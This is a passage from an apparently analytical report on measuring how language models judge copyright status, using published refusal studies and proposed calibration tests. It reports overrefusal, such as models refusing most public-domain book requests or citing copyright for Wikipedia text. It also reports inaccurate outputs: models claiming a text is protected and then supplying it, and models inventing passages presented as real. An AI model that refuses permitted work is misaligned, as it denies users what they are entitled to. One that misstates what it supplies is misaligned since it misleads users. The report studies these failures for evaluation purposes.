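| Vicuna (13B) | 521.7 | 3,446.8 | 0.151 | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca (7B) | 3.6 | 158.5 | 0.022 | 0% | 0% |
| Luminous (70B) | 6.2 | 217.8 | 0.028 | 35.7% | 32.8% |
| OpenGPT-X (7B) | 0.3 | 0.0 | – | 4.4% | 4.5% |

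GPT-4 copied about 43 times as much from the public domain books as from the protected ones. Still, about 7% of its answers about protected books contained a passage over the limit, and it refused 19% of requests for public domain books, nearly always citing copyright.

GPT-3.5 had the same ratio as GPT-4 but refused 91% of the requests for public domain books, so a good ratio can hide severe overrefusal. Between the June and November 2023 versions, GPT-4 reached that ratio by copying less from protected books and more from public domain ones, while GPT-3.5 reached it by cutting its copying from protected books by about 98% and from public domain books by about 89%.

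Alpaca's result is a bigger problem for the method, because this small model never refused, yet its ratio was as good as GPT-4's. Mueller and colleagues think excerpts from public domain books are more common in training data, so Alpaca may have memorised a little of those books and almost nothing of the protected ones. The control removes the confound only if a model has memorised both sets of books equally well.

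The labels also need checking. Mueller and colleagues followed the European rule and counted a book as public domain if its author died before 1954. That rule could have produced wrong labels for the United States. It would have counted George Orwell's *1984* as public domain, for example, although the book is still under copyright there. None of the 20 books they chose has this problem, since even the newest, *The Great Gatsby*, is in the public domain there.

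Some of the "protected" labels are wrong in other countries. C. S. Lewis died in 1963, so Canadians have been free to copy *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* since 2014.

The test is also too easy because publication dates alone separate the two groups. The newest public domain book is from 1925 and the oldest protected one, *The Hobbit*, is from 1937. A model that treated only books published before 1930 as public domain would classify all 40 correctly without knowing anything about renewals, translators or countries.

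### Refusals in SHIELD

Liu and colleagues tested eight models in 2024 with five sets of English texts:

- 100 bestselling books in the public domain in most countries
- 50 bestselling books under copyright in most countries
- 20 books under copyright in some countries but not in others
- 100 famous poems labelled as public domain
- the lyrics of 100 of the most-streamed songs on Spotify, all protected

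The tests used two ordinary kinds of request. A direct request asked for the first 100 words of a book, or for a whole poem or song. A prefix request gave the model the first 50 words of a text with no instruction, to see whether it would continue. The main results for public domain texts include only the average of the two kinds, so the comparison below uses averages throughout. Differences are in percentage points, and a model that judges status well should have a large positive difference.

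| Model | Protected books refused | Public domain books refused | Difference | Protected lyrics refused | Public domain poems refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 0 | 87% | 81% | +6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% | −17 | 2.5% | 14.5% | −12 |
| Gemini Pro | 3% | 3.5% | −0.5 | 4.5% | 0.5% | +4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 3.5% | +6.5 | 48% | 3.5% | +44.5 |
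| GPT-4o | 49% | 2% | +47 | 58.5% | 1.5% | +57 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 3.5% | +0.5 | 1% | 2% | −1 |
| Llama 3 | 5% | 4% | +1 | 3% | 1.5% | +1.5 |
| Mistral | 1% | 1% | 0 | 1% | 1.5% | −0.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku refused three-quarters of the book requests whether or not copyright protected the book, so its refusal to supply *A Tale of Two Cities* was typical. Mistral also refused protected and unprotected books at the same rate, but that rate was close to zero. It still copied little protected text, probably because it had memorised little.

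Gemini 1.5 Pro refused only requests for public domain books. Liu and colleagues counted answers blocked by a safety filter as refusals, which may explain this odd result. A filter that blocks output that matches existing text would most often block the texts the model has memorized best, which include many classics.

GPT-4o distinguished the two groups best. It refused 98% of direct requests for protected books but none of the prefix requests, an average of 49%. It apparently recognised a request for a book much more readily than the book's opening words. GPT-3.5 Turbo was selective mainly with songs, refusing 95% of direct requests for protected lyrics but only 18% of those for protected books.

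### Books that are free in only some countries

For the 20 books with mixed status, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 5% of direct requests and GPT-4o refused 80%. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4o was more aware of copyright, but they did not say whether the models should have refused.

Publication dates partly show whether the models judged status correctly for users in the United States, where eight of the 20 books were in the public domain in 2024. GPT-4o refused 16 books, so it unnecessarily refused at least four that were in the public domain there. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only one, so it failed to refuse at least 11 of the 12 protected books.

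Four of the 20 books have entered the American public domain since 2024: *A Farewell to Arms* and *The Sound and the Fury* in 2025, and *As I Lay Dying* and *The Maltese Falcon* in 2026. Anyone who reused the 2024 labels for American users would now mark those four wrongly.

The set of public domain poems has similar problems. Seven are by Robert Frost, whose work is still protected in Germany. Emily Dickinson's "Tell all the truth but tell it slant" first appeared in 1945 and William Carlos Williams's "This Is Just To Say" in 1934, so their status in the United States depends on whether their copyrights were renewed. A model may have been right to refuse these poems, but the test would have counted the refusal as an error.

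### Do models respond to copyright notices?

Two other studies examined what models do when the user supplies the text. In *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave six models passages from protected books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation. They asked the models to repeat, paraphrase or translate the passages, or to extract parts of them. Some passages had their original copyright notice, some had only "All Rights Reserved" and some had no notice. *Bridging the Copyright Gap* repeated the experiment in 2025 with 12 models and with passages presented as images.

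The table gives refusal rates for some of the better-known models. Those for the last three are for passages without a notice.

| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (2024 study) | 22.2% | 12.0% | 13.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024 study) | 53.3% | 4.7% | 0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o (2025 study) | 90.7% | 52.8% | 7.8% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3.7 (2025 study) | 21.9% | 0.03% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
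| Gemini 2.0 (2025 study) | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.04% | 1.1% |

GPT-4o refused nearly every request to translate a passage but few requests to paraphrase one, although a close paraphrase of a novel can also infringe copyright.

The notices had less effect. In the 2024 study, only GPT-4 Turbo clearly reacted to them. In the 2025 study, adding the original notice as text raised Claude 3.7's average refusal rate from 6.7% to 28.2% and GPT-4o's from 61.7% to 72.6%. Gemini 2.0's rose only from 0.6% to 3.6%.

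Both studies treat more refusals as better compliance. All these passages were protected, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, which makes the results hard to use as evidence of good judgement. A stronger reaction to copyright notices isn't always better either, because a model that recognises a recent book doesn't need the notice. A notice with a recent date is useful evidence, though, when the text is unfamiliar.

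Some of the refusals that the studies counted as correct would also be overcautious. In one of Xu and colleagues' sample requests, the user supplies a paragraph and asks for its third sentence. Repeating that sentence would rarely harm the copyright owner.

*Bridging the Copyright Gap* ran a small check for overrefusal by testing its CopyGuard system on material without copyright, in 80 interactions per set, and found no refusals. That is encouraging, but a true refusal rate of almost 4% could still produce zero refusals in 80 attempts.

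### What is known about newer models

The newest model in these text studies dates from early 2025, so the rates above don't describe the assistants people use in late 2026. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported obtaining long passages of protected books from commercial assistants.

The closest test of more recent models, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), uses photographs. It asked 11 models to choose images for commercial websites, merchandise and presentations. Half of the 200 images were public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service, and the other half were similar photographs from a commercial library. The models could use a tool to open a notice giving each image's copyright status.

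When the task didn't mention copyright, Claude Opus 4.5 chose a protected image about 38% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Choosing at random from an evenly divided pool would give 50%. When the instructions told the models to respect copyright, the rates fell to about 11% and 13%. Among 176 human participants, the rate was about 36% without that instruction and 2% with it.

Hui and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which a model had chosen a protected image. In about 45% of them, the model had never opened the notice. In another 25%, it had read the notice and used the image anyway, sometimes because it assumed the user had already obtained the rights.

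Even a user's remark that licences didn't matter made Claude Opus 4.5 choose protected images less often, about 20% of the time, perhaps because the remark brought up copyright. The same remark made the open-weight models choose them more often.

These results suggest that an assistant with a lookup tool may need an explicit instruction to use it. They don't show whether the models can work out a text's status, because the notices gave the answer. The models always had a public domain alternative, so the test couldn't detect overrefusal.

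*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT models occasionally cited copyright when they refused to repeat text from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's licence allows copying, so copyright was not a good reason to refuse.

*CopyShield* (2026) tests ways to stop models from reproducing memorised books, but uses five public domain novels as stand-ins for protected ones. This lets other researchers share the texts and repeat the experiment. But a model that correctly identified the novels as public domain and supplied them would fail the test.

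*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) uses ten pairs of requests to test the copyright awareness of Minerva-7B, an Italian model. In one pair, the user asks either for the full lyrics of Adriano Celentano's song "Azzurro" or for the story behind it. The model's tendency to refuse did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two kinds of request after a correction for multiple comparisons. The pairs also vary what the user wants while the song's legal status stays the same, so they don't test whether the model can tell protected texts from unprotected ones.

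No published test seems to compare how the leading assistants of late 2026 treat protected and public domain texts, so their rates of overrefusal and underrefusal are unknown.

### Testing one fact at a time

A better test would use matched pairs of requests that differ in one fact, chosen so that it changes the correct answer. In the table, the user is in the United States in 2026 unless the row gives a different place or year.

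| Fact that changes | Public domain | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Publication year | William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* (1930) | Faulkner's *Sanctuary* (1931) |
| Translator | *Anna Karenina*, translated by Constance Garnett (1901) | *Anna Karenina*, translated by Richard Pevear and Larissa Volokhonsky (2000) |
| Country | *The Waste Land*, for a user in the United States | *The Waste Land*, for a user in Britain |
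| Renewal | An invented American novel from 1955 with a notice but no renewal | The same novel, renewed in 1983 |
| Today's date | *Sanctuary* on 1 January 2027 | *Sanctuary* on 31 December 2026 |

The two Faulkner novels came out only a few months apart, so a general impression that one is old and the other new won't help the model. Real books always differ in other ways, such as fame. Invented books avoid this problem because the tester can write the whole record and change only one line.

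The test needs real books to show whether the model can recall or find the facts, and invented books to show whether it can apply the law to facts it has been given. A model that does well only on invented books mainly needs better lookups. A model that fails on both needs help with the rules, perhaps from ordinary code that does the date arithmetic.

Invented books are also easy to replace. *RefusalBench* (2025) warns that models can memorise or overfit to fixed sets of test questions, so a tester could generate new titles, dates and renewal records for every round.

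Some pairs of requests should differ only in a fact that doesn't affect copyright status. Removing the copyright notice from a page of a 2025 bestseller should not change the answer, and neither should adding a professor's 2003 notice to a page of Dickens. Without such pairs, a model could score well even if it reversed its answer whenever the request changed.

The model should get credit for a pair only if it handles both texts correctly. If each pair has one protected and one public domain text, a model that always refuses scores zero, and so does a model that always supplies the text. A model that refused 75% of requests at random would get both texts right in 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%, of pairs.

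### Scoring the status, the reason and the action

An assistant can give correct information about a text's status and still respond badly. Mueller and colleagues saw GPT-4 give the correct publication date of a public domain book and then say it was under copyright. GPT-4 also said it couldn't supply a protected text and then supplied a significant passage from it. This happened in about 3% of the answers they checked for it.

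The test should therefore give separate scores for stating the status, giving the reason and acting on it. The tester can ask for the status and the reason in one conversation and request the text in another, so that the first answer doesn't influence the second. Suppose the user is an American asking in 2026 for the first page of *As I Lay Dying*, which is in the public domain there:

| Stated status | Stated reason | Action | What probably went wrong |
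|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain | 95 years have passed since publication | Supplies the page | Nothing |
| Public domain | 95 years have passed since publication | Refuses | A company rule, a trained habit or a filter overrode the judgement |
| Public domain | Faulkner died more than 50 years ago | Supplies the page | The model applied the wrong rule and was lucky |
| Protected | Faulkner died less than 70 years ago | Refuses | The model applied the wrong country's rule |

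The third answer would pass a test that scored only the model's action. But the same reasoning would lead the model to supply *Sanctuary* before its copyright expired, since Faulkner died in 1962. The second pattern would also appear if a product rule, such as ChatGPT's refusal to imitate named authors, were stricter than copyright law.

The action score has to account for how much text the user requests. Refusing to quote one sentence for a review is different from refusing to reproduce a chapter, and a summary may be the right response to a request for a protected chapter. The tester should therefore include short, medium and long requests and decide in advance which responses are acceptable for each.

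Testers also need a separate category for invented text, which is neither a refusal nor a copy. Llama 2 made up a passage and presented it as the real one in 39% of the labelled answers about public domain books. Liu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I apologize", which would miss a model that changed the subject without refusing. Mueller and colleagues read a sample of answers, which is slower but distinguishes these cases.

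Memory can still distort the action score. An assistant that fails to supply a Faulkner page may be unable to recall it rather than overrefusing. The tester can reduce this problem by putting the page in a document the assistant can open.

For tests that rely on recall, a book published after the model was trained can show how much matching text arises by chance. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) cautions that this control is imperfect, because a new book may quote older texts that were in the model's training data.

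The tester should give the model the user's country and the current date, and run every request with and without web search. A large improvement with search would suggest that the model lacked facts. If search makes no difference, the model may not be using it, like the agents that never opened the notices in *Copyright-Bench*.

Haviv and colleagues recommend treating benchmark results as signs of where a system needs work rather than as legal verdicts, because infringement also depends on matters such as fair use that no single measure captures.

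### Building a reliable answer key

Labels that depend on an American copyright renewal are the hardest to establish. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) describes how to do this for films. The researchers collected registrations and renewals from the printed Catalog of Copyright Entries and later renewals from the electronic records. They also looked for renewals of the screenplays and of the works the films were adapted from. This produced a set of 61 popular films that are probably in the public domain.

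Language models can help read the old records for books. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) reports that a model extracted 96.58% of titles and 97.20% of registration numbers correctly. Assuming that errors in the two are independent, the researchers estimate that about 380 of 424,059 books (0.09%) would wrongly end up in the public domain group.

That assumption is probably too optimistic, because a smudged page can make both the title and the number hard to read. The estimate also covers only mistakes in reading the records, not a missing volume or a renewal filed under a magazine's name. A test with a few hundred books is small enough for a person to check every label against the page images.

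Each label should state the country, edition and date for which it is correct, so the tester can update it each January.

### The Brier score and the calibration table

A test should also ask for the probability that each text is protected. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how far such probabilities are from the truth:

**Brier score = the average of (stated probability − outcome)²**

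The outcome is 1 if the text is protected and 0 if it is in the public domain. An assistant that gives a protected text a 90% probability of being protected scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If the text is in the public domain, the same estimate scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most.

A calibration table groups the texts by the stated probability and compares it with the share that turned out to be protected. Here is an invented result for 100 texts, half of them protected:

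| Stated probability | Texts | Actually protected | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 18 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |
| 98% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 18 points |

This assistant's Brier score is 0.204. Texts that it rates as more likely to be protected are protected more often, but it is much too confident when its estimates are near 0% or 100%.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes a common summary of these gaps, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap, weighted by each group's share of the texts. Here it is 0.4 × 18 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18 = 14.4 points.

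Calibration error can be misleading by itself. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a calibration error of zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. In the example, an assistant that answered "50%" for every text would do this, but its Brier score would be 0.25, worse than the overconfident assistant's 0.204.

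*CALIBER* (2026) therefore separately reports AUROC, which measures how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. For copyright, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen protected text gets a higher probability of being protected than a randomly chosen public domain text, with ties counting as half. It is about 79% for the overconfident assistant and 50% for the one that always answers "50%".

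The first row of the table matters most for deciding whether to supply a text. If the threshold for supplying a chapter is 4.8%, as in the example, the assistant would supply all 40 texts that it rated at 2%, and eight of those are protected. An average over all 100 texts partly hides this problem.

### Do current models know when they are right?

Recent studies of other subjects give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated Brier scores from their stated confidence. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence, but two did better than the human tester. Scores generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models weren't always better calibrated.

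In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found severe overconfidence on a much harder task. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it succeeded only 10.3% of the time. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Stating 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.092.

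That result probably exaggerates how overconfident the model would be about copyright. The model chose the conjectures that looked most promising, so it was likely to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated. Working out a copyright term is also much easier than solving an open problem in mathematics. But the study shows that a very capable model can state probabilities that are far from its success rate, so a company shouldn't rely on a model's estimates of copyright status without testing them.

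If the error is consistent, the company can correct for it. In the invented example, it could treat a stated 2% as 20% and a stated 98% as 80%. The Brier score would fall from 0.204 to 0.178, and the assistant would no longer supply the 40 texts in the first row without a lookup. The assistant would still need better facts to distinguish the eight protected texts from the other 32.

The company should check the correction on new texts, including enough with a low estimated probability of being protected. To be 95% confident that fewer than 4.8% of the texts an assistant would supply are protected, a tester needs a random sample of about 60 such texts, none of them protected. If one is protected, the same conclusion requires a sample of nearly 100.
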